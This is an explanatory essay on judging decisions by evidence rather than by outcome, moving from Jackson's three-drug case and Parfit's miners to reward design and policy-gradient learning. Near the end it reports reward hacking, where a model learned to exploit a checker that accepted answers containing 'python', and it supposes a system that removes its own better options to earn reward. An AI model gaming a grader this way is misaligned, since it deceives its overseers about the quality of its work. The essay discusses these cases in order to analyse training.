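# Rewarding outcomes or decisions: how reinforcement learning can punish sound choices that turn out badly

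## A doctor's choice and a learning system's reward

A careful decision can turn out worse than a careless one, because results depend partly on chance and on facts that nobody could have known beforehand. Philosophers, statisticians, doctors and poker players have found reasons to judge a decision separately from its result. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The reward usually depends on what happened after the action, whether or not the action was sensible at the time.

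### Three drugs

In the standard philosophical example, from Jackson (1991), *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, a physician, Jill, must choose a drug for her patient John, who has a minor skin complaint that is worth treating. Drug A is "very likely" to relieve the complaint but won't cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman later made the partial relief from drug A certain, which simplifies the arithmetic. Smith (2011), *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, sets out his version in full.

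Suppose relief is worth 60, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000. The expected value of a choice is the average of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Drug A has only one possible result, so its expected value is 60. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of curing or killing the patient, so the expected value of either is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450. Feldman (2006) points out in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that the name is a little misleading, because it does not refer to the amount anyone expects to get. A patient who takes drug B or C ends up at either 100 or −1,000, never at −450.

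The exact figures matter little. On Zimmerman's own numbers, the safe drug is worth 40 and either gamble −25; on Feldman's, the values are 75 and 0. With relief at 60 and a cure at 100, drug A stays ahead as long as the bad result of the gamble is worth less than 20, as death surely is. Jill's evidence matters much more. B would become the better choice if she found evidence that made her more than about 96 percent sure it was the cure.

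What Jill *objectively* ought to do now differs from what she *subjectively* ought to do. The first is what would be best given all the facts, including those she cannot know. The second is what is most sensible given the evidence she has when she chooses. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, drew this distinction in nearly the same terms, and later renamed the two senses "fact-relative" and "evidence-relative". For Parfit, the subjective sense depends on what the agent has reason to believe, so a doctor cannot excuse a foolish prescription by appealing to her foolish beliefs.

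Jill objectively ought to prescribe whichever of drugs B and C is the cure. Drug A can't turn out to be the best choice, and Jill knows this when she prescribes it. It is still the sensible choice, and almost anyone would want their own doctor to make it.

The two answers can't be reconciled by telling Jill to do whatever is *most likely* to be objectively best. That advice would be disastrous, because it would lead her to choose B or C, which each have a one-in-two chance of being best, over A, which has none. Parfit makes the same point with ten trapped miners, who are all in one of two flooding shafts, with equal probability. Closing the right floodgate saves all ten and closing the wrong one drowns them all, while closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is certain not to be the best of the three options, but it saves nine men, while closing either of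 the others saves five on average.

People switch easily between the two senses in ordinary speech. In an example from Mason (2013), *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Jill gives John drug A, later learns that blood type determines which drug cures, and says that B would have been the right thing to prescribe. John, told the same news, can say that she did the right thing in giving him A, without contradicting her. Philosophers dispute which of the two senses morality is really about, but most accept the distinction.

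### Sound decisions, bad results

Both oughts concern the choice. The realised outcome, what actually happened afterwards, is a further matter, and crossing it with the quality of the decision gives four combinations. Michael Mauboussin's investment book *More Than You Know* reproduces a grid by the decision researchers Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker that gives each a name:

| | Good result | Bad result |
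|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | Deserved success | Bad break |
| **Unsound decision** | Dumb luck | Poetic justice |

Mauboussin's example of dumb luck is a blackjack player who holds seventeen and asks for another card. Nine of the thirteen ranks would have taken him over twenty-one and lost him the hand, but he drew a four, and the dealer said "Nice hit." The medical article *I would rather be vaguely right than precisely wrong* gives the example of a drunk who drives home from a party and arrives safely. The statistician Mark Otto, in Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), thinks dumb luck does the most damage of the four, because people are rewarded before anyone notices that the process was flawed, and they repeat what worked.

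Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found the field of decision analysis in the 1960s, held that the quality of a decision cannot be judged by its outcome, according to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*. That seems right for a single outcome, but a long record of outcomes can be decent evidence about how someone decides. For example, a blackjack player who keeps drawing on seventeen will be poorer by the end of the month, and his losses will reflect his method.

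Luck, the part of a result that does not come from the choice, has two sources. *A Framework for Clinicians to Improve the Decision-Making Process*, written for people deciding when injured athletes may play again, separates randomness in the problem itself from gaps in what the decision-maker knows. Jill's difficulty is a gap in knowledge, because drug B was already either a cure or a poison before she looked at it. When an athlete passes every test and then gets hurt again, the cause may just be chance.

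Jackson's case can't illustrate a sound choice that turns out badly, because the safe drug gives 60 every time. A second patient, for whom none of the three drugs is available, can fill that corner of the grid. On the same scale, leaving this patient untreated is worth 40. The doctor could instead give a *sound treatment*, which cures 95 patients in 100 and seriously harms the other five, or a *reckless treatment*, which does slightly better than an ordinary cure 99 times in 100 but otherwise causes a catastrophe reaching well beyond the patient, such as an infection that spreads through the hospital.

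| Option | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drug (A) | 60 for certain | 60 |
| Either gamble (B or C) | 100 with probability 0.5, −1,000 with probability 0.5 | −450 |
| Leaving the patient alone | 40 for certain | 40 |
| Sound treatment | 100 with probability 0.95, −200 with probability 0.05 | 85 |
| Reckless treatment | 120 with probability 0.99, −10,000 with probability 0.01 | 18.8 |

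The sound treatment is worth 45 more than doing nothing, on average. But it leaves one patient in twenty 240 worse off than doing nothing would have, and that patient's family may find it hard to see that the treatment is good on average. The reckless treatment is worse on average than doing nothing, though almost nobody who receives it would guess so. A doctor who gave it to fifty patients would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing excellent results in all fifty. Mauboussin describes a share that follows the same pattern. It has a 75 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of falling 10 percent, so its owner usually gains but loses 1.75 percent on average.

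### What a learning system learns from

One reason to care about the quality of Jill's decision, as well as John's skin, is that she will have other patients. The philosopher Richard Chappell makes this point in *Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2010) with a demon who sets a puzzle like the miners' case, with prisoners' lives at stake. If the demon planned to play again, nobody would want it to give the next puzzle to a gambler, even one whose last gamble had succeeded. Future cases are also what matter in reinforcement learning, because the purpose of training is to produce a rule for handling situations that have not come up yet.

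That rule is the *policy*. A learning system in the doctor's place with the second patient takes in a description of the patient, and its policy gives each available action a probability, such as 50 percent for leaving the patient alone and 50 percent for giving the sound treatment. The system picks an action according to those probabilities, something happens to the patient, and the system receives a reward. Each such run is a *sampled attempt*. In a game or a long task, an attempt contains many actions and the rewards are added together. When developers train a language model this way, the situation is a prompt, the attempt is an answer, and the reward is often a single score for the whole answer.

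*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) defines the goal as the policy with the highest *expected* total reward. This standard is very close to the subjective ought. If the rewards match the values in the table, the best policy for the second patient always gives the sound treatment, even after a patient comes to harm, because 85 is more than 40 or 18.8.

But nobody gives the system the figure 85. Often its designers do not know it either. The system has to find its way towards the better policy from sampled attempts, and one widely used family of methods for doing so is the *policy gradient*. Its basic form is an algorithm named REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has three steps: run a complete attempt under the current policy, add up the reward that followed each action, and then shift the policy to make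 those actions more or less likely, depending on the total. For a single action the shift is

θ ← θ + α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the system's adjustable numbers, α is a small positive step size, and G is the total reward received. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. Williams's name for the algorithm is an acronym of the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, spells it out as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". Lambert suspects that Williams chose the word first and then found a phrase to fit it.

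The "offset" is b, the *baseline*, usually an estimate of how well the policy does on average in that situation. Leaving the patient alone earns 40, and without a baseline, that positive reward would make doing nothing more likely every time the system did it. If the policy is split evenly between doing nothing, which earns 40, and the sound treatment, which earns 85, its average is 62.5. Subtracting that average leaves −22.5 for doing nothing, so the update makes it less likely. The difference between what an action earns and the policy's average is the action's *advantage*. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

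Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the baseline does not depend on which action the system took. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so a bonus or penalty that is the same for every action does not change the update on average. It does change how widely single updates scatter around that average. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes this argument and gives the benefit as faster and steadier learning. The system is not given the figure 62.5, just as it is not given 85. In the algorithm that Kevin Murphy presents in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it learns an estimate of the baseline alongside the policy.

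Suppose the system gives the sound treatment once, using a simple policy with one adjustable number (the log-odds of treating) and a step size of 0.001. If the patient recovers, the reward is 100, the measured advantage is 37.5, and the probability of treating the next such patient rises from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent. If the patient comes to harm, the reward is −200, the measured advantage is −262.5, and the probability falls to about 46.7 percent. The evidence, the choice and the true advantage of treating (22.5) are the same in both cases.

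The reward normally reflects one realised outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* compares the procedure to ordinary training on labelled examples, except that the labels are the system's own past actions, weighted by their results, or "how good they turned out to be". *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the sampled total as an unbiased estimate of the action's value, often with high variance. It is right on average, so luck can cancel out over enough attempts, but any single estimate may be far off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value, and trusting estimates of this kind too early, among the field's practical pitfalls.

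The reward also doesn't show what the objectively best choice would have been. A system that gave John the safe drug would receive 60 without learning whether B or C was the cure. If it gambled on B and happened to be right, it would receive 100 and become slightly more likely to give its next patient a drug that kills half the time.

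## Which "ought" philosophers think matters

Suppose a doctor in Jill's position gambles on drug B and cures her patient. She has done what she objectively ought to have done, but not what she subjectively ought to have done. Philosophers disagree about whether she acted rightly.

*Objectivists* think she acted rightly, because the right act is the one that is in fact best. G. E. Moore defended this view in 1912, and Peter Graham gives it a qualified defence in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. *Prospectivists* think she acted wrongly, because the right act is the one that is best on the agent's evidence. Jackson holds one version of this view, and Michael Zimmerman argues for another in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (2007).

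A third answer is that "ought" has two senses, and that the useful question is how they are related. Andrew Sepielli's *Subjective and Objective Reasons* introduces this answer with an example from American football. In 2000 the San Francisco 49ers picked the quarterback Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played a regular-season game for them, and passed over Tom Brady, who became one of the greatest quarterbacks in history. Some people say the 49ers should have picked Brady. Others say they shouldn't have, because Carmazzi was the smart choice given what anyone could have known. Sepielli calls the philosophers who argue over which of these is correct "Debaters". "Dividers", who include Parfit and Sepielli himself, think the 49ers should have picked Brady in one sense but not in the other.

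### Jackson's argument and the replies

Jackson used the three drugs to attack the view that people ought always to do what will actually have the best results. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. Jill should prescribe the safe drug.
2. If she should prescribe it, she is morally obliged to prescribe it.
3. So she is morally obliged to prescribe the safe drug.
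4. If objectivism is true, she has no such obligation, because one of the other drugs would do more good.
5. So objectivism is false.

Step 4 only spells out what objectivism implies, so an objectivist has to reject step 1 or step 2.

Feldman rejected step 1. In 1986 he described a case with the same structure and, as Mason reports, insisted that the right thing to do is what is objectively best, however dangerous it looks. Mason comments that an example can't settle the matter by itself, since an objectivist may not share the intuition. That is fair, but Feldman's position has an awkward consequence in one of Zimmerman's cases. A doctor driving to a patient reaches a fork with three roads. One will take 30 minutes, one will take 25, and one will take two hours because of roadworks. She knows which is the 30-minute road but can't tell the other two apart. She tosses a coin to choose between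 those two and arrives in 25 minutes. Feldman's position implies that she took the road she ought to have taken. But Zimmerman thinks the patient, though glad to see her so soon, would be right to be angry if he learned how she had chosen, because she had wronged him by taking a needless risk with his health.

Graham rejects step 2. According to Spelman, Graham agrees that Jill should prescribe the safe drug, but takes this "should" to be practical rather than moral. On this view, prescribing the safe drug is sensible but morally wrong. That sounds less odd if we distinguish wrongness from blame, as Moore did. Suppose a driver shoots out of a side road without slowing down, and the main road happens to be empty. On Moore's view, the driver may well be to blame but has done nothing wrong.

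Objectivists also think that a person can do wrong without being to blame. In one of Graham's cases, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the switch is ordinary, but it is wired to a bomb that will kill twenty people. For an objectivist, Chen would do wrong by flipping it but would not be to blame. She would even be to blame for *not* flipping it, since as far as she knows she would be refusing a small favour that is no trouble. Objectivists think blameless wrongdoing happens all the time, for instance when someone mistakenly takes a stranger's identical jacket from a cloakroom.

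Jill's case is harder for objectivists, as Zimmerman points out. Unlike Chen, who has no idea that she is doing wrong, Jill knows that the safe drug isn't the best one. If objectivism is true, she does wrong deliberately, and ignorance doesn't excuse her. Zimmerman's argument, as Smith lays it out, relies on the premise that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious doctor in Jill's place would prescribe the safe drug, so prescribing it can't be wrong.

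Graham answers that some wrongs are worse than others. As Richard Chappell summarises the view in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a conscientious agent will accept the certainty of a minor wrong to avoid the risk of a much graver one. Suppose we measure a wrong by how far the result falls short of the best available. On the values used earlier, the safe drug falls short by 40. Either gamble has an even chance of falling short by 1,100, an average of 550. A doctor who wants to do as little wrong as possible on average will therefore choose the safe drug.

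This agreement always holds when wrongs are measured this way. An option's average shortfall is the average value of the best available result minus the option's own expected value. The average value of the best available result is the same whatever the doctor chooses, so the option with the smallest average shortfall has the highest expected value. An objectivist who reasons this way will write the same prescriptions as a prospectivist, and the two will disagree only about whether to call them right.

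Spelman thinks objectivists still have a problem, because of how people talk about obligations. Even if Jill said in hindsight that she should have prescribed B, she would hardly say that she had *violated a moral obligation* by prescribing A. This is decent evidence about the word "obligation", but an objectivist can reply that saying someone violated an obligation is an accusation, and that Jill has done nothing to deserve one.

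### The adviser at the mine

Graham also argues for objectivism, starting with a case of advice. Someone has promised to turn on a light at six o'clock, and all her evidence indicates that it isn't six yet. A friend who knows that it is six tells her that she is morally obliged to turn on the light. What the friend says seems true, although nothing in the promiser's own evidence supports it.

Parfit's case of the trapped miners, which Donald Regan anticipated in 1980, raises the same issue with more at stake. A rescuer is about to close the gate that is sure to save nine of the ten miners when an engineer, who knows that the men are in the first shaft, tells her, "You ought to close the first gate." The rescuer would be foolish to answer, "No, that's false, because on my evidence I ought to save nine." Objectivists explain this by saying that it was true all along that she ought to close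 the first gate, and she has only just found out.

Mason instead takes the engineer's remark as short for "the evidence from my point of view points to closing the first gate." The rescuer will naturally ask what that evidence is, and once she has it, closing the first gate will be best on her evidence too.

Chappell's reply seems stronger. It is that people also give this sort of advice when they know only a little more than the person they are advising. Suppose the engineer has heard faint tapping and is 80 percent sure that the men are in the first shaft. Closing the first gate would save eight on average, so she will still recommend the gate that saves nine, although she knows that it isn't the best of the three. If she is 95 percent sure, closing the first gate would save nine and a half on average, so she will say that the rescuer ought to close it. That advice would be sensible even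 if the men turned out to be in the other shaft. In both cases, her "ought" depends on her evidence. The fully informed adviser gives the objectivist's answer only because her evidence happens to include all the relevant facts.

People's judgments once everything is known also matter. Suppose the rescuer picks one of the two risky gates by guesswork and saves all ten. In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) thinks that the rescuer ought not to have done it, that she should feel guilty and that bystanders should blame her. But Andrić notes that intuitions can differ in other cases, such as that of Oedipus, who killed a man who, on the best evidence he had, was not his father. When Oedipus learned the truth, he judged that he had done wrong, and many people would agree. Andrić doesn't resolve this tension.

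### Whose evidence counts

Prospectivists have to say what they mean by the agent's evidence. Mason divides this into three choices, which are whether to use the agent's actual beliefs or those it would be rational to have, her own probability estimates or rational ones, and her own values or the correct ones. Mason reads Jackson as combining the agent's actual beliefs with the true account of value. Zimmerman disregards what the agent happens to think and considers only what her available evidence would justify her in thinking. Mason prefers the standard of a reasonable person, because a perfectly rational person would never get into many of the situations that real people do.

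The view at the far end is *subjectivism*, in the narrow sense that an agent's obligations depend on what the agent actually believes. Spelman defends it and accepts the consequence that Hitler acted permissibly in commanding genocide if he believed it was best. Most people will take this as a reason to think sincere belief isn't enough to make an act permissible.

What counts as "available" evidence is also unclear. Zimmerman observes that people affect what evidence they have, so they can be obliged to gather it. Perhaps the doctor should have found out where the roadworks were before she set off to see the patient. Even so, once she is at the fork and doesn't know, she ought to take the 30-minute road.

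Smith has two objections to the premise in Zimmerman's argument that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. One concerns near-certainty. Suppose Jill has been reading moral philosophy, and her evidence gives objectivism a 0.9998 chance of being correct, and therefore gives prescribing the safe drug a 0.9998 chance of being wrong. Zimmerman allows conscientious people to run such risks, and Jill should obviously still prescribe the safe drug, because the alternatives are so dangerous. The same is true if the chance is 0.99998. But if she goes from being almost sure that prescribing it is wrong to actually believing so, then under Zimmerman's premise she can no longer conscientiously prescribe it. Smith sees no reason why losing so little doubt should change whether she may prescribe the drug.

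The other objection turns Jackson's argument against prospectivism itself. Harry is a doctor whose patient, Renee, has a tremor. He can do nothing, or he can give one of two treatments, and any of the three might be followed by a cure. At worst, doing nothing will cost Renee the use of her right foot, one treatment will cost her the use of her left hand, and the other that of her right hand. Smith scores these worst cases at −30, −110 and −160. Harry has no idea how likely any of them is. All he has to go on is a remark from a reliable senior colleague, who tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. (Smith stipulates that Harry can't get the colleague to say more.)

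Doing nothing is therefore wrong by the prospectivist standard, and Harry knows it. But he can't tell which treatment is right, and a bad guess could leave Renee without the use of a hand. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing. If Jill's case refutes objectivism, then Harry's case refutes prospectivism and supports the rule of minimizing the worst possible loss instead. Someone could then invent a doctor who knows too little to apply that rule either. Smith concludes that arguments of this form can't establish any theory as the single correct account of obligation.

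Mason accepts that the objection works against versions of prospectivism that use the beliefs of a reasonable person, since a real doctor may know that she falls short of that standard without knowing what it recommends. Mason replies that a theory of rightness sets a goal, and some people will be unable to work out how to reach it. But she admits that an objectivist can say the same. This weakens Jackson's reason for preferring prospectivism, that an ethical theory needs "a story from the inside" that an agent can act on. Feldman had already argued that utilitarians who move to expected value because actual results are impossible to foresee still face the complaint that their theory is impractical. Zimmerman (2006) concedes that there may be no very helpful answer to someone who asks what to do when she doesn't know what she ought to do.

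A more modest point still holds, and Mason builds her own case on it. Almost everyone agrees that Jill should not gamble with John's life, so morality seems to concern risk as well as results. Smith can accept that too, because she thinks people have both an objective and a subjective "ought", and that the two can conflict.

### Two oughts with different jobs

In Chappell's version of the two-oughts view, what someone objectively ought to do is what an ideal observer would hope they choose. Someone who violates only the objective ought may just be unlucky or uninformed, while someone who violates the subjective ought shows a failing as an agent.

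Graham and Zimmerman reject this view. They think a conscientious person who wonders what to do is asking one question. Zimmerman adds that telling her, "Objectively you ought to do A, but subjectively you ought to do B," doesn't help, because she will still want to know which to do.

Sepielli denies that she will. On his account, what people subjectively ought to do is make their best attempt at doing what they have objective reason to do. A businesswoman does not have to choose between making money and making her best attempt at it. Likewise, Jill has already taken into account that the safe drug isn't the best thing for John's skin, so when she concludes that she should prescribe it anyway, she has nothing left to decide. Chappell agrees, and thinks each side of the debate is half right. He thinks a conscientious person ultimately cares about how well things actually go, and decides by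 the subjective ought because it gives her the best prospect of their going well.

Knowing what the objective ought requires doesn't always mean that one should do it. Muñoz and Spencer show this in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, assuming that a person who ought to do a specific thing also ought to do the more general thing it involves, as someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. The rescuer at the mine knows for certain that she objectively ought to close one of the two risky gates, because closing one of them would save everybody. Yet she must not close either. If an adviser told her only that she objectively ought to close one of those two gates, the advice would be true, but following it might well kill ten men.

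The two-oughts view looks like the best of the three. It explains why both answers about Tom Brady sound right, and it doesn't depend on the premise Smith attacks. It also leaves less to argue about than the literature suggests, since nearly everyone in the debate would give John the safe drug. Sepielli's Debaters can answer that a verdict of "wrong" also affects whether people apologise, offer compensation or step in to stop somebody else.

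### Praise, blame and reward

People can judge whether a choice was right by one standard and respond to it by another. Dorsey (2012), in *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, treats objective morality as fundamental but still thinks blame and punishment are closely tied to the subjective ought. In his example, Miles frames Dave for murder, and trustworthy witnesses and strong physical evidence connect Dave to the crime. Dorsey thinks the people who decide to punish Dave do the wrong thing but make the right decision on the evidence, and they have no reason to blame themselves when the truth comes out.

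Dorsey asks whether blame would be appropriate, whereas utilitarians have long asked whether praise and blame would do any good. Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that someone deciding which qualities to praise should consider how useful the praise will be, which may differ from how useful the quality is. J. J. C. Smart later imagined a man who rescues a drowning stranger from a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, and the stranger turns out to be Hitler. Smart judged the rescue wrong because of what followed, but thought that people should praise the rescuer and perhaps even give him a medal. Wanting to save lives usually leads to good results, and a medal encourages it.

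A reward in reinforcement learning works like Smart's medal, because it changes what the system will do later. So an objectivist can believe that the doctor who cured her patient with drug B acted rightly, and still not want to reward a learning system for a gamble that it would then be more likely to repeat.

This conclusion depends on several premises. The designer must choose rewards for their effect on later choices, not because the system deserves them. The designer must also want good results on average, since someone who cared only about the best possible case might welcome more gambling. The system must face the same uncertainty in later cases. If B's success showed that B cures everyone with John's blood type, and the system can check blood types from now on, it should learn from that result. Finally, someone must be able to judge what the evidence supported, because a grader who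 is bad at this could do more harm than a reward based only on results. None of these premises is about what makes an act right, so Moore could have accepted them all.

The question of whose evidence counts has a practical consequence here. If the reward depends only on the information the system had, the system loses nothing by failing to look for more. Chappell raises a related problem in arguing against treating right action as a goal in itself. People could make sure of acting rightly by becoming hopelessly incompetent, because morality would then require very little of them. Similarly, a system that earned the full reward whenever it chose the best available option could make that easier by getting rid of its better options beforehand. It would gain nothing from this if the reward depended on the expected value of its choice, because losing a good option would then lower its reward.

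## Three ways to score a choice, and when luck averages out

Suppose a learning system takes over Jill's job and prescribes for many patients like John. Nothing in a patient's notes shows whether B or C is the cure, and the odds are again even. The system's designer has to score each prescription. She could use the value of the result, which is 60 for relief, 100 for a cure and −1,000 for a death. She could use the shortfall from the best option in hindsight, as might suit an objectivist who measures wrongs by their size. Or she could score by the objective ought, giving one point for the drug that was in fact best and none for any other.

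| Reward | Average for the safe drug | Average for either gamble | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised value | 60 | −450 | Safe drug |
| Shortfall from the best option | −40 | −550 | Safe drug |
| One point for the objectively right drug | 0 | 0.5 | Gambling |

Measuring by shortfall takes 100 off every score, so the safe drug stays 510 ahead.

The one-point rule reverses the ranking. The safe drug is never the best of the three, so it always earns nothing, while each gamble earns a point for half the patients. A system that starts by choosing evenly among the three drugs averages a third of a point. The safe drug's advantage is then −1/3 and each gamble's is +1/6, so training makes the system choose the safe drug less often. Eventually it gives every patient B or C, which kills half of them. It then averages half a point per patient, the highest average possible under this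 rule without knowing which drug is which.

More training would not help, because the error comes from the one-point rule rather than from luck. The rule gives zero both for settling for relief and for killing the patient, so it ignores the difference in value that makes the safe drug sensible. Marking language models' answers only as right or wrong can fail for a related reason. The other two rules keep that difference, and under them only luck can mislead the system.

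### Why one unlucky patient doesn't spoil the lesson

Realised value can still be very misleading about a single case. For the second patient, with a baseline of 62.5, a cure gave the sound treatment a measured advantage of +37.5 and a harm gave it −262.5. The mean is

0.95 × 37.5 + 0.05 × (−262.5) = 22.5

One harmed patient undoes the effect of seven cures, but there are on average nineteen cures for every harm, so the probability of treating still rises. Attempts in which the system does not treat the patient also raise it, because they make inaction less likely.

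The same argument works for any number of actions and any pattern of luck. Averaged over everything that can happen in situation s, the policy-gradient update is

α × Σ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) × (E[G | s, a] − b)

where the sum runs over the available actions, and E[G | s, a] is the average reward for taking action a in situation s. Once the situation and the action are fixed, so is the direction of the update, ∇ log π(a | s). Only the reward still varies with luck, and the update simply multiplies the direction by the reward minus the baseline. Averaging over luck therefore replaces the reward with its mean. Two actions with the same mean reward get the same average push per attempt, even if one always pays 60 and the other pays either 1,000 or −880.

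The situation s includes only what the policy can see. If B cures half of the patients whose notes look like John's and kills the other half, the average reward for prescribing B is halfway between the reward for a cure and the reward for a death, even though B was certain either to cure or to kill each patient. So a designer who rewards only results will, on average, push the system towards what it subjectively ought to do, without having to judge its evidence herself.

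In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second player, "nature", and split the total reward into three parts: the policy's average, the effect of the system's own actions (skill), and the effect of nature's moves (luck). For the doctor, a cure is 62.5 + 22.5 + 15 and a harm is 62.5 + 22.5 − 285. The skill term is 22.5 both times. The luck term is +15 in nineteen cases out of twenty and −285 in the other, so it averages zero. In the paper's example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins a million dollars. Neither choice of numbers was better, so the difference between the two results is all luck.

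The shortfall rule keeps the same average gap between choices even when the best option in hindsight is worth more for some patients than for others. Without the reckless treatment, the best result for the second patient is 100 if the sound treatment would work and 40 if it would do harm, which averages 97. Treating falls short of this by 12 on average and doing nothing by 57, so the gap between them is still 45.

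Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, prove more generally that a baseline can depend on facts hidden from the policy, or even on later events, without changing the average update, provided the action doesn't influence them. Whatever those facts or events are, the action probabilities still add up to one, so the baseline's effect on the update averages to zero, as it does for an ordinary baseline.

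A baseline of this kind can also make learning much faster. Mao and colleagues trained a system to send incoming computing jobs to one of two servers, where the best rule is to pick the shorter queue. A burst of large jobs right after a good decision made that decision look bad, and a system with an ordinary baseline had trouble learning the rule. A baseline that accounted for the actual sequence of jobs reduced the variance of the updates by a factor of 50 and raised the final test reward by 33 percent.

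*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the proviso about influence with a football match. Alice plays badly, but her team wins because her new teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. Ordinary training would make all of Alice's mistakes more likely. Since Alice didn't make Megan good, the baseline can legitimately be raised afterwards to reflect Megan's skill, and Alice then gets almost no credit for the win. The patient's recovery, however, is partly due to the doctor's treatment, so raising the doctor's baseline because of it would cancel the effect the system is supposed to learn.

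### How many patients it takes

An average over many cases doesn't help if the system has seen only a few. Suppose someone tries the sound treatment on some patients and compares their average result with 40, the average expected without treatment.

| Patients treated | Harms needed to pull the average below 40 | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 1 or more | 18.5% |
| 8 | 2 or more | 5.7% |
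| 16 | 4 or more | 0.7% |

As the number of patients grows, the chance of being misled rises before it falls. With four patients, a single harm is still enough to make the treatment look worse than doing nothing, and any of the four could be harmed. With eight patients, one harm leaves the average at 62.5, and it takes two to make the treatment look worse than doing nothing.

A policy-gradient system that takes small steps behaves much as if it calculated this average before deciding. With the step size of 0.001 used earlier, nineteen cures and one harm, in any order, would move the probability of treating from 50 percent to roughly 55 percent. Large steps give much more weight to the latest outcome. At a step size of 0.1, a single harm would cut the probability from 50 percent to about two in a million.

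### Marking errors

Much of the recent research on noisy rewards is about grading errors rather than bad luck. If a patient dies after a sound treatment, the low reward accurately reflects a bad outcome, whereas a grader that fails a correct answer gives the wrong reward. When luck is the only source of noise, rewards average out to the expected value of the choice, which is what the designer wants the system to learn. If the grader makes errors, the system may learn something else, because the average reflects whatever the grader tends to reward.

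If the errors are random, they do limited damage. Suppose a grader passes 10 percent of wrong answers and fails 20 percent of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still earn more. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index, or J, and it equals one minus the sum of the two error rates.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed how J affects training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular policy-gradient method for language models that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. In their mathematical model, a system with a positive J ends up as accurate as one with a perfect grader but takes longer to get there. If J is zero, the system learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. When they trained a small language model to write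 Python programs, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

The claim that random marking errors only make training take longer assumes that training is unlimited and nothing holds the system back. Developers usually stop after a fixed amount of training, and many add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove that with such a penalty, random marking errors leave the system strictly worse off at the end of training than it would be without them, though still better than where it began. This is because the errors weaken the effect of the reward but not the penalty.

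In practice, random errors often cause only small losses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 programming problems and sometimes inverted the test results for all of its answers to a prompt. When they inverted 20 percent of these groups of answers, the final score was within one percentage point of the score from training on correct results. The 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a somewhat larger loss is possible. With 30 percent inverted, the score was about two points lower than with correct results, and with 40 percent it dropped substantially.

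Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one, or three-fifths of it when p is 20 percent. Errors that affected individual answers did more harm because they also distort the comparisons within a group. At a rate of 10 percent, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while inverting whole groups at the same rate lowered it to 0.891.

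These figures don't apply to all bad marking. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys, which are wrong in the same way every time the question comes up. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained only on wrong keys did almost as well as one trained on right ones. Zhu and Kang found that about 16 percent of those "wrong" keys were correct. With these removed, the model scored 8 to 10 percent lower than one trained on clean data. They also corrected 372 of 600 examples in a set of database questions written and answered by people. Models trained on the uncorrected versions were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

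Errors that a system can learn to trigger are worse still. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they happen. In one experiment it describes, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts whether systematic errors will slow training, stall it or wreck it.

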